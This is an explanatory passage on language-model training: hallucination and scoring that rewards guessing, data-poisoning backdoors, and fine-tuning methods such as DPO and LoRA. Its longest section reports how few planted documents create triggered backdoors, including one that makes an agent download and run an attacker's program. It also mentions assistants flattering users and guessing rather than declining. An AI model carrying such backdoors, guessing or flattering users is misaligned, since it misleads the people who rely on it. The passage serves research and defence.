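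Now suppose that "Ask your pharmacist" comes next in half of the leaflets and 2% of the posts, and that the earlier phrase makes no difference once the kind of author is known. A model that ignores the phrase should give the sentence a probability of about 0.07. A model that uses it should give about 0.46, because it weights the two kinds of author by how likely each is given the phrase. When the sentence does follow, using the phrase lowers the loss on it from 2.69 to 0.78. Over many documents, training therefore favours parameters that lead the model to pick up signs of the author and continue in the same character. The network need not contain a separate description of a pharmacist or a forum user.

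Experiments on single words show a simpler effect of the same kind. Michaelov and colleagues describe an experiment by Misra and colleagues in which putting "airplane" before "I want to become a" made BERT, an older Google model, give "pilot" a higher probability. In Michaelov and colleagues' own tests, words related in meaning to the rest of the sentence also had higher probabilities than word frequency and five-word sequences could explain. These results concern a text's subject, which is easier to vary than its author, so the claim about authors rests mainly on how the loss is calculated.

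A base model can assign a high probability to the correct dose in text that reads like a medicine leaflet, and to a wrong dose in text that reads like a careless forum post. If a customer's question is full of slang and mistakes, the most likely continuation may be a reply from another forum user. Fine-tuning is supposed to make the model respond consistently as a careful assistant, though narrow fine-tuning can change this character in unexpected ways. A test that uses only well-written questions could miss the worse answers that badly written questions may get.

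### Why models invent facts

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model produces. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. They attribute hallucinations partly to pretraining and partly to the tests that developers use afterwards.

The first part assumes that the training text contains no errors at all. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the same source as the training text and half of them random false ones. Any language model can sort the pile: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and invalid otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that sorts badly must also write false statements:

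error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error − (valid answers / wrong answers) − calibration error

For birthdays the second term is tiny, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The calibration error measures how far the model's probabilities, taken together, differ from the real frequencies. Pretraining tends to keep it small, since a model that is systematically too confident or too cautious could lower its loss by correcting the bias. If the model can't tell true birthdays from false ones, its sorting error is close to one half, and nearly all the birthdays it writes will be wrong.

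How often this happens depends on how many facts are missing from the model's training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate this with a method due to Alan Turing. Suppose a small corpus mentions birthdays ten times: Einstein's five times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of two local councillors once each. Two of the ten mentions concern people who appear only once, so Turing's method estimates a 20% chance that the next birthday mentioned belongs to someone who isn't in the corpus. The model can't work out that person's birthday, because no rule connects people with their birthdays. But it has learned that sentences about birthdays usually include a date, so it gives one too.

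From this, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit that holds with a probability of at least 99%. For birthdays it is

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − calibration error

where N is the number of training examples. If 20% of the examples state a birthday that appears only once, and the calibration error is zero, the limit is about 8% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million. It approaches 20% as the corpus grows. Country capitals appear so often that the limit for them is close to zero.

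The proof assumes that each question has one correct answer, which can be written only one way and is drawn at random, unrelated to the other answers. It also assumes that the questions come from the same source as the training text. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors if the text contains mistakes or a fact has several wordings. The assumption that answers are unrelated narrows the result more. An earlier version of the argument, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), distinguishes arbitrary facts from systematic ones, which follow from rules. A branch's telephone number is arbitrary, so the limit applies to it. A model can get a systematic fact right without having seen it before, such as that 15 tablets last five days at three a day. *Innovation* (2026) describes a related condition in the 2023 proof, which in its simplest form requires all unseen statements to be equally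 likely to be true. Real facts often don't meet this condition, because a model that doesn't know when a branch opens can still guess that 9 a.m. is likelier than 3 a.m.

#### Scoring that rewards guessing

Even so, a finished assistant need not hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that used a small database and a calculator, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, though it would predict text poorly. Fine-tuning could move a language model toward this behavior, but they argue that developers choose between models using tests that reward guessing.

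Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess is worth 0.3 points on average and abstaining is worth 0. If a wrong answer loses a point, the guess is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, and abstaining is better. With a penalty of t/(1 − t) points, guessing is worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

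In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), the same four researchers tested the effect on 4,326 factual questions. They used a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains unless it judges the two answers consistent. Each share of wrong answers below is the difference between two scores in the article, one of which deducts a point for each error.

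| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard cut wrong answers by a third to two thirds, but it would make every model look worse on a leaderboard that counts only correct answers. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. Even with the penalty stated, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard when a wrong answer lost them 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better to decline every question. The researchers ran the models on default settings, so the table is a poor guide to which model is best.

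For a pharmacy chain, a wrong dose is far worse than "please ask a pharmacist", so it should deduct many points for errors when it compares assistants. Kalai and colleagues concede that their remedy is somewhat artificial, because customers rarely say how sure they want an assistant to be.

#### Objections

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the theory includes both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes but doesn't separate them experimentally. The study compares questions about obscure works that exist with questions that have no answer. The model is about equally unable to retrieve the facts in both cases, but the honest answer differs. Without such a comparison, a made-up reference could result from either cause, and changing how tests are scored would help with only one.

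Others dispute that better scoring could ever solve the problem. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that every language model must hallucinate on some inputs. Their proof counts any disagreement between the model's output and the correct one as a hallucination. That would presumably include "I don't know", which would explain how Kalai and colleagues can reach the opposite conclusion. A pharmacy needs to distinguish a wrong dose from a refusal, so Kalai and colleagues' definition, which separates them, seems more useful. *The System Hallucination Scale* describes another cause that has little to do with exams, the tendency of fine-tuned assistants to agree with their users.

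The scoring explanation is also convenient for companies that build models, and three of its four authors worked at OpenAI when they first published it. Developers can reward "I don't know" in their own training regardless of how public leaderboards score it.

#### Rates in 2026

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test called AA-Omniscience. It has 6,000 expert-level questions on subjects including law, health and software, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*. The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model can raise it by declining questions it would get wrong. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero in late 2025, and the best scored 13.

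Scores have risen a lot since then. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now leads with 44, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has 43. Claude Fable 5.1 answers 67% of the questions correctly, which implies that it answers about 24% wrong and declines most of the remaining 9%. GPT-5.5, from earlier in 2026, answers 57% correctly and about 37% wrong. So newer models make fewer errors, but when Claude Fable 5.1 doesn't have the right answer, it gives a wrong one about 70% of the time rather than declining. These are hard questions, and error rates on everyday ones should be much lower.

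MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, has the lowest rate of wrong answers among the questions it fails to answer correctly. The rate is 1%, so it declines almost every question it can't answer. A model with less knowledge therefore doesn't necessarily invent more answers, which supports the view that guessing partly results from training. But a model can also reach 1% by declining nearly every question, which would make it useless to a customer.

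### Pattern-matching or procedure

Some critics' description of all this as mere pattern-matching is too broad if taken literally. An induction head matches patterns, but it follows a procedure that also works on names that were not in its training text. The larger OLMo-2 models went from choosing familiar names to making correct comparisons, although their training text contained no special lessons. The smaller models, trained on the same kind of text, kept choosing by position, so a larger network may learn a rule where a smaller one relies on a cue.

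Arithmetic is harder to classify. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found that rule-of-thumb neurons in three Llama models mostly follow the same rules whether a calculation appears in symbols, words or computer code, though agreement was lower for division. A model that had only memorised the look of common calculations would not show this consistency. In *Modular Arithmetic*, the neurons for a range such as 900 to 999 belonged to a part of the network that handles the hundreds digit, and the one for even numbers to the part that handles the units. These neurons may be pieces of a digit-by-digit method, though the study looked closely at only a small number of them.

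*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) found less evidence of a general method. In five models, arithmetic and language tasks used largely separate parts of the network. Even parsing sentences and parsing arithmetic expressions, which are similar tasks, had little overlap. So a model may learn something useful about nested brackets without applying it to nested clauses. The researchers used only one technique to find the relevant parts, and another might show more overlap.

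Sometimes a model has a reliable procedure and doesn't use it. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and told it to give only the number, it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. The question is hard partly because these models receive the word as a few tokens rather than eight letters, and spelling it out avoids that problem. How competent a model looks on this question can therefore depend on whether it writes out the steps. An employee who checks the pharmacy's assistant on the number of tablets in a prescription should test it in the form customers will use, and vary the quantities and wording, because a right answer to one version may not carry over to the next.

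## How many planted documents change a model

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of planted documents mattered far more than their share of the training text. Earlier research on poisoning in pretraining usually assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the text, such as 0.1%. That assumption made larger models look safer, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would have to write more of it.

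### 250 documents at every size

The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier research found makes good use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, giving eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination, they planted 100, 250 or 500 documents at random positions in the training text, and they trained each resulting setup three times with different random seeds.

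The planted documents created a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. This behaviour is fairly harmless, but researchers can measure it in a base model. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests is harder to study, because a base model hasn't yet learned to refuse them.

Souly and colleagues measured gibberish by its perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. An average loss of 2.30 gives a perplexity of 10, about the same uncertainty as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. Random tokens have a very high perplexity because the preceding tokens don't help predict them. The team had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. A rise of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down.

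The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked at every model size with 250. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. With 500, the backdoor also appeared at about the same stage of training in all the models.

The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the share is tiny:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens

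420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%

The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's standard 12 billion training tokens. If that share had determined the attack's success, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents to be as badly affected as the smallest.

In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's, 250 such documents would make up about 0.000007% of the tokens. But that corpus is about 23 times larger than the largest one in the experiment, so the result may not hold for a corpus that large. The experiment also doesn't show where the threshold lies between 100 and 250 documents.

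### Language switching and fine-tuning

Producing gibberish requires no skill, so Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and resumed its training from a copy its developers had published from the halfway point. They varied the share of planted examples from 0.1% to 5% and measured the attack success rate, which is how often the planted behaviour appears in tests that include the trigger. The rate was similar at every share once the model had seen the same number of planted examples.

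Earlier training on clean text did not protect the model either. The team resumed training about a quarter of the way through, about halfway, and almost at the end, this time with batches made up entirely of planted examples. In each case the model learned the backdoor after about four batches. But four batches hold about 4,100 examples, far more than 250, so the number needed depends on how the planted text is spread out as well as on the behaviour.

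The pattern was the same in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the number of planted ones needed. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo the switch to German. Between 50 and 90 planted examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. According to a formula they fitted to these results, a dataset 100 times larger needs only about five more planted examples. Such formulas are rough, and others might fit about as well.

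The step size used in training made a bigger difference. With the smallest GPT-3.5 dataset, 20 planted examples were enough at the largest step size and 90 at the smallest. A smaller step size may therefore raise the number an attacker needs, but it also makes the model learn more slowly from good examples.

Suppose a contractor slips 90 bad examples into the data that the pharmacy chain uses to fine-tune its assistant. Adding thousands of good examples would probably not dilute them enough. The chain would do better to check who wrote each example and read it before training.

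### Why a count may matter more than a share

Larger models tend to learn more from each example. Souly and colleagues suggest that this could make up for any dilution of the planted documents by the additional clean text these models train on.

The researchers also suspect that a backdoor takes a minimum number of successive updates to learn. In the Pythia tests, the model needed more planted examples when they were packed into a few batches. Fifty planted examples in one batch are averaged into a single update, whereas spreading them over 50 batches gives the model 50 updates, each starting from where the last one left off. If 250 documents were scattered at random over the roughly 700,000 updates in Olmo 3's pretraining, there would be about a 95% chance that no two shared an update. But a single document also counts for less in the average when the batch is larger, so the number of updates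 can't be the whole explanation, and the researchers leave the question for further study.

A third explanation, inferred from how the loss works rather than from the experiments, is that ordinary text rarely contradicts a rare cue. False pages about a pharmacy's Sunday hours compete with correct ones, so 250 of them have less influence against 2,000 correct pages than against 1,000. But when a cue appears only in the attacker's documents, every example of it continues as the attacker wants, however large the corpus is. The model can then lower its loss on those documents without doing worse on anything else. Souly and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but researchers could do so by adding clean documents that contain the cue and measuring how many it takes to stop the backdoor from forming.

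### What later training removes

The 72 models are of little use for measuring how long a backdoor lasts, because the planted documents were scattered through the whole of training. With 250 documents, on average only about 0.4% of training came after the last one. To study fading, Souly and colleagues first trained Pythia until the switch to German worked almost every time, then trained it on clean text for at least 1,700 more updates. The success rate fell slowly, and the size of the drop depended on how the planted examples had been spread. The team tried only three arrangements and drew no general rule.

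In another run, which began near the end of Pythia's training, the decline was roughly logarithmic, so each further drop of the same size took several times as much clean training as the one before. Clean text hardly ever contains the cue, so training on it doesn't directly correct the behaviour. It probably weakens the backdoor only because it changes parameters that the backdoor also depends on.

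Fine-tuning was much more effective. Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia on 2,000 examples of German questions answered in English, and the attack's success rate fell almost to zero. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, about 100 such examples brought it below 30%. The researchers meant this to resemble safety training, in which developers show a model harmful requests followed by refusals. But the test favoured the defender, because the examples directly addressed the language of the answer. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted may have no relevant examples.

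The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, a short summary of the work, reports that 250 documents were enough for "every model we tested". Those were base models with at most 13 billion parameters, and the planted behaviour was gibberish. Souly and colleagues also state that they haven't demonstrated an attack that survives realistic fine-tuning. The experiments therefore don't support the claim in some press accounts that 250 documents can permanently corrupt any model.

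Souly and colleagues describe two studies from 2024 with mixed results on whether backdoors survive later training. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues trained two backdoors into Claude models. The backdoors survived standard safety training, especially in larger models and in models that reasoned privately before answering. Because the researchers added them by fine-tuning, the study didn't show whether text from the web could have the same effect. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang and colleagues planted text that made up 0.1% of the pretraining data. A backdoor that made models produce gibberish survived fine-tuning, but one that made them comply with harmful requests mostly didn't. The researchers trained models of up to 7 billion parameters, the larger ones on less text than is usual for their size.

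### A planted action that survives fine-tuning

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed a backdoor from raw text to a finished agent, a model that writes commands for a computer to carry out. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, mostly clean text from FineWeb. The planted documents linked a cue to downloading and running a program from an attacker's address. They then fine-tuned each model only on clean data, with about 144,000 example answers, 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers, and 200 automatically scored tasks.

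They tested two kinds of cue: a rare string that an attacker would have to put in front of the agent, and ordinary text that might occur naturally in a user's request. They ran the agent 32 times on each test prompt and counted the prompts on which it took the planted action at least once. The table gives these figures next to the average for a single try, all after the last stage of fine-tuning.

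| Parameters | Natural cue, at least once in 32 tries | Natural cue, single try | Rare cue, at least once in 32 tries | Rare cue, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Repeated tries raise the figure a lot. If the planted action has probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once is

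1 − (1 − p)^32

Over 32 independent tries, a 1% chance per try becomes a 28% chance of at least one success, and 5% becomes 81%. The 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 10.9% per try, which would give about 97%, but the measured figure was only 51.9%. It was lower because the action was concentrated in certain prompts and training runs, and a prompt that never triggers the action still scores zero after 32 tries. Hu and colleagues argue that 32 tries is the fairer measure because an attacker needs only one success among many users. The single-try figure is better for estimating the risk in one request from one user.

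The averages also hide large differences between runs. Hu and colleagues trained each model three times. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the natural cue, the result in 32 tries ranged from 24% to 84%, compared with 88% to 97% for the largest model.

Fine-tuning made the backdoor easier to see. The largest model took the planted action on 30% of prompts with the natural cue before fine-tuning, and on 92% after the first stage. Hu and colleagues explain that a base model hasn't learned the format in which an agent receives requests and writes commands. Once it learns that format, it can use what it learned from the planted documents. A developer who tested only the base model could therefore underestimate the backdoor.

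#### Natural and rare cues

The natural cue worked far better than the rare one, but this doesn't settle whether rarity protects a backdoor, because the test prompts also differed. Prompts with the natural cue asked for help setting up software, where the planted action, downloading and running a program, is often a sensible step. Prompts with the rare cue asked for unrelated tasks, such as checking files, and the researchers had removed any that called for a download. Models trained without planted text never took the action with either cue, so the poison caused it in both cases.

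Whether an attack works depends on how the planted documents are worded as well as how many there are. All the figures above come from the more effective of two ways of writing the documents. With the other, the largest model took the action on only 3.2% of prompts with the natural cue, even in 32 tries.

#### How much text this took

Here, a share of 0.1% is 100 million tokens, in roughly 500,000 documents. That is about 240 times as many tokens as in the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used. Hu and colleagues also tried smaller amounts, with one training run for each. With the rare cue and 2,500 documents, the largest model took the action on 1.4% of prompts in 32 tries. With 50,000 documents, it did so on 0.8%, so at these levels chance differences between runs seem to matter more than the amount planted.

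With 250 documents, the planted action never appeared after fine-tuning in any of five runs, which covered all three model sizes. The documents averaged about 200 tokens instead of 1,680, the behaviour was a specific command instead of gibberish, and the team measured it after fine-tuning, so this isn't a failed replication of the earlier experiment. But it is further evidence that 250 documents don't reliably produce a lasting backdoor. Hu and colleagues cite the earlier work as showing that such behaviour survives fine-tuning, but it almost disappeared when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a model poisoned in pretraining.

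One result can't be explained by the number of planted documents alone or by their share of the training data alone. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 planted documents took the action on 20.8% of prompts with the rare cue. Models of the same size trained on 100 billion tokens with about ten times as many planted documents averaged only 4.0%. The extra clean text may have weakened the backdoor, or the first model may have been unusually susceptible, but one run isn't enough to tell which.

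The pharmacy's assistant only answers questions, so a backdoor of this kind could not make it run commands. If the chain later lets the assistant run programs, for example to update delivery records, the chain should limit which commands it can run. Hu and colleagues recommend such limits, along with human approval for risky actions, because they work even if nobody knows the cue. Approval takes staff time, though, and a narrow list of permitted commands makes an agent less useful.

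### General damage

Planted text can also make a model slightly worse at predicting all text, even without a cue. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan studied this general damage, rather than backdoors, in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (2026). They trained poisoned models and matching clean ones, then compared their perplexity on clean text. If the clean model has a perplexity of 20 and the poisoned one has 21, the damage is 5%.

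A simple argument predicts that the damage should grow with the square of the poisoned share. Imagine a model with one parameter, and let x be its distance from the value that is best for clean text. The clean loss is lowest at x = 0, so its curve is flat there, and nearby it rises by about ½hx², where h measures how sharply the curve bends. The loss on the poisoned text usually has its minimum somewhere else, so at x = 0 it still has a slope, g. If a small share ε of the text is poisoned, training minimises approximately

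½hx² + εgx

The slope of this expression is hx + εg, which is zero when x = −εg/h. The parameter therefore moves in proportion to the share. Putting that value of x into the clean loss gives

rise in clean loss = ½h(εg/h)² = ε²g²/(2h)

For small changes, the rise in loss is about the same as the relative rise in perplexity. The loss curve is flat at the bottom, so the first small movement of the parameter barely raises the loss. Doubling the poisoned share should do four times the damage, and a tenth of the share should do only a hundredth. Halder and colleagues prove a version of this result for any number of parameters.

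The measurements didn't follow this rule. In models built like Olmo, the damage was roughly proportional to ε^a, where the exponent a was not a whole number, changed during training and differed between model sizes. The exponent matters when the amount of poison is small. If it is 1.5, for example, cutting the poisoned share to a tenth would reduce the damage to about a thirty-second, instead of a hundredth.

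Halder and colleagues prove that a smooth loss with a well-defined minimum allows only whole-number exponents, so real training must break one of those assumptions. They suggest that the loss is almost flat in many directions, so some combinations of parameters can change a lot while barely affecting it. Training ends before these combinations settle, and even a small amount of bad text can move them a long way. The researchers found many such directions in a model with 168 million parameters, but the link between those directions and the measured exponent depends on assumptions they haven't confirmed in real language models.

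General damage is a poor warning sign of a backdoor. At a share of 0.00016%, 250 documents would do about 6,000 times less damage than poison at 1% if damage were proportional to the share, and about 39 million times less if it were proportional to the square of the share. These figures are extrapolations, because Halder and colleagues used much larger shares than most backdoor studies, but direct tests support them. Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. Developers therefore need methods designed to find backdoors.

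### Whether larger models are safer

These results seem to disagree about model size, largely because the researchers planted different things and kept different quantities fixed.

| Study | Planted behaviour or effect | Amount planted | Measurement | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Gibberish after a cue | The same number of documents at every size, with more clean text for larger models | Perplexity of a base model's output | About the same success |
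| Hu and colleagues | A computer command after a cue | 0.1% of the same 100 billion tokens at every size | Planted action in 32 tries, after fine-tuning | More success |
| Halder and colleagues | General damage, with no cue | Various shares, mostly larger than in studies of backdoors | Perplexity on clean text | Damage rises more steeply with the share |

In the first study, the larger models were also trained on more clean text, so the effects of size and dilution might have cancelled out. But when Souly and colleagues kept the size fixed and halved or doubled the clean text, the results stayed similar. For the gibberish attack, neither model size nor the amount of clean text seems to matter much within the range they tested.

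In the second study, all the models trained on the same amount of clean text, so larger models didn't have extra clean text to offset their ability to learn from few examples. The behaviour also took more skill, since the agent had to recognise the cue in a new request and write a working command. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at keeping a rare association through fine-tuning. *Sleeper Agents* supports this, though its backdoors came from fine-tuning.

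Planted opinions can behave differently from backdoors. In experiments by Graf and colleagues, clean fine-tuning weakened a planted preference for one company more in larger models than in smaller ones. A preference doesn't depend on a cue, so clean examples about similar questions may weaken it directly, but they rarely affect a response to a particular cue. This explanation fits both results, but nobody has tested it by planting a preference and a backdoor in the same models.

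Hu and colleagues expect the largest commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested. That is a long extrapolation from 4 billion parameters, and the study didn't include the extra training on higher-quality text that commercial developers often do before fine-tuning. Still, none of these experiments gives the pharmacy chain a reason to choose a larger base model as protection against backdoors.

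## Fine-tuning a base model into an assistant

If a customer asks a base model "Do you deliver on Saturdays?", it may reply with three more questions, because questions on web pages often come in lists. Fine-tuning teaches the model to answer by making useful answers much more likely than the other kinds of text it learned to predict in pretraining. This takes far less data than pretraining. Olmo 3 trained on trillions of tokens of raw text, then on about 2.3 million example answers. A pharmacy chain couldn't afford to pretrain a model, but it can fine-tune an existing one on a few thousand examples.

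Both stages adjust the same parameters, but fine-tuning usually changes them only slightly. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes work by Liu and colleagues, who compressed the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version to about one bit per parameter with little loss of performance. The parameters usually take 16 bits each.

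### Learning from example answers

Supervised fine-tuning uses requests paired with the answers the developer wants. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write out the usual loss. The model processes the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, and then the request, but the loss counts only the tokens of the answer:

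loss = −sum of ln p(answer token | system prompt, request, earlier answer tokens)

Suppose the answer is "Yes, until noon" and the model gives those three words probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The loss is 1.61 + 0.69 + 0.22, or about 2.53. The words of the question add no terms to the loss, so the model doesn't learn to write customers' questions or copy their spelling mistakes. The question still affects the loss, because the probability of each word in the answer depends on it.

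Supervised fine-tuning suits a developer whose staff can write good answers. It works well for tone, format and simple rules, such as referring medical questions to a pharmacist. But the loss depends only on how likely the model is to produce the written answer, so training doesn't reward a different reply that is just as good, or penalize a dangerous reply more than a harmless mistake.

### Learning from preferences

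Judging two answers is often easier than writing a good one. In preference training, people or another model choose the better of two answers to the same request. The older way to use these choices is to train a separate reward model that predicts them, then train the language model to get high scores from it. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a poor reward model can badly affect the result. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO for short, that needs no reward model. Its loss for one pair of answers is

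loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(p(better) / p_ref(better)) − ln(p(worse) / p_ref(worse))])

Here p is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a whole answer, and p_ref is the probability from the reference model, a frozen copy made before preference training. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(-z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The developer chooses β, which controls how close the model stays to the reference.

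At the start, the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves the probability of the worse one, the term in brackets becomes ln 2 − ln 0.5, or 1.39. The loss then falls to 0.63 if β is 0.1, and to 0.41 if β is 0.5. A larger β therefore lets the model fit the ratings with a smaller change.

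The formula comes from a trade-off that *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes between earning high rewards and staying close to the reference model. The best solution multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Rearranging this gives the reward as β × ln(p/p_ref) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a given request. Subtracting one answer's reward from another's cancels the constant, so the training program never has to compute it.

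The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers change relative to each other. If the probability of the better answer halves and that of the worse one falls to an eighth of its original value, the loss is the same 0.63, although the model has become less likely to give either answer. A developer should therefore check what the model writes as well as the loss.

DPO suits qualities that people can recognise more easily than define, such as clarity or tact. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open how well DPO works on requests unlike those in the training data, compared with methods that use a separate reward model.

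### Learning from checkable tasks

For some tasks a program can check the answer. In reinforcement learning on such tasks, the model writes its own answers and the program gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, write the quantity to maximise as

average reward − β × KL divergence from the original model

The KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another by averaging the logarithm of the ratio between them. In the hand calculation about Sunday opening, one training step changed the probabilities of "closed", "busy" and "open" from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.46, 0.22 and 0.32. The KL divergence of the new set from the old is about 0.20, and it would be zero if nothing had changed.

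A common version of the method compares several answers to the same question. Suppose the model makes eight attempts to calculate how many tablets a customer needs, and two are right. Each right answer gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 0, so the average is 0.25. Subtracting that average gives each right answer a value of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore works best when the model already succeeds some of the time. It suits calculations and computer code, but it is much harder to use for advice, because no simple program can tell whether a reply to a worried customer is good.

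### Training fewer numbers

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the cost of all three methods. It freezes the original parameters and learns a small addition to each of the large tables of numbers, called matrices, that the developer selects. A matrix of 4096 by 4096 has 16,777,216 entries. LoRA replaces a free choice of changes to all of them with the product of two narrow matrices, one of 4096 by 16 and the other of 16 by 4096:

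new matrix = old matrix + (4096 × 16 matrix) × (16 × 4096 matrix)

Each narrow matrix has 65,536 entries, so training adjusts 131,072 numbers, 0.78% as many as in the original matrix. The product is also a 4096 by 4096 matrix, but every row in it is a combination of the same 16 rows. This number, 16, is called the rank. A higher rank allows more varied changes and takes more memory.

LoRA suits a company that has limited hardware or wants several assistants from the same base model, since it can store a small file for each. In tests by Vergara-Browne and colleagues, LoRA needed more storage than a prompt or a small set of examples but reached higher scores. However, training relatively few numbers doesn't protect against bad data, as later experiments on refusals show.

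### Selecting abilities or adding them

*LIMA* (2023) made an early case that fine-tuning mostly brings out what a model already has. It fine-tuned a model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Evaluators tended to prefer this model's answers to those of Alpaca 65B, which had 52 times as much fine-tuning data, though they generally preferred GPT-4's. The LIMA model responded safely to only 80% of 30 sensitive requests, and to just 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, so the small set of examples seems to have taught it to answer well more thoroughly than to be cautious.

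The superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which style and format to use. Critics objected that "knowledge" and "abilities" were too vague to test. Vergara-Browne and colleagues replaced them with something measurable, the length of the shortest program that makes a given model reach a given score. The program includes any prompt, examples or added weights, but excludes the model and standard software.

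Researchers found that very short programs could greatly improve language models' scores on school maths problems. They tested Olmo 3 base models and SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters. Without help, these models answered between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems correctly. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3's score to 72.2%. A program that small is far too short to teach mathematics, so the model must already have had the ability. The shortest programs mostly put a few worked examples in the prompt.

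Reaching the best possible score can take much more. SmolLM3's mathematics score stopped improving only at about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model itself. The version its developers fine-tuned scored 82.8%, while the best adaptation of the base model scored 58.4%. Some of that gap may come from familiarity, since the developers' fine-tuning data included the practice questions for the test.

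*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) measured how much of a fine-tuned model's behaviour could come from simply restyling the output. Restyling accounted for a large part of the change from fine-tuning, especially in safety, but not all of it. By Vergara-Browne and colleagues' account of the study, restyling did poorly on reasoning, though they doubt that it is a fair test of what a base model already contains.

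"Mostly selects" is therefore a good description of teaching a model to follow instructions, but a less accurate one of long training on difficult problems. The pharmacy chain should first try a base model with a few examples in the prompt. If the model still can't work out how many days 28 tablets will last, a few hundred fine-tuning examples may only teach it to give wrong answers in the right format.

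### Loss of earlier skills

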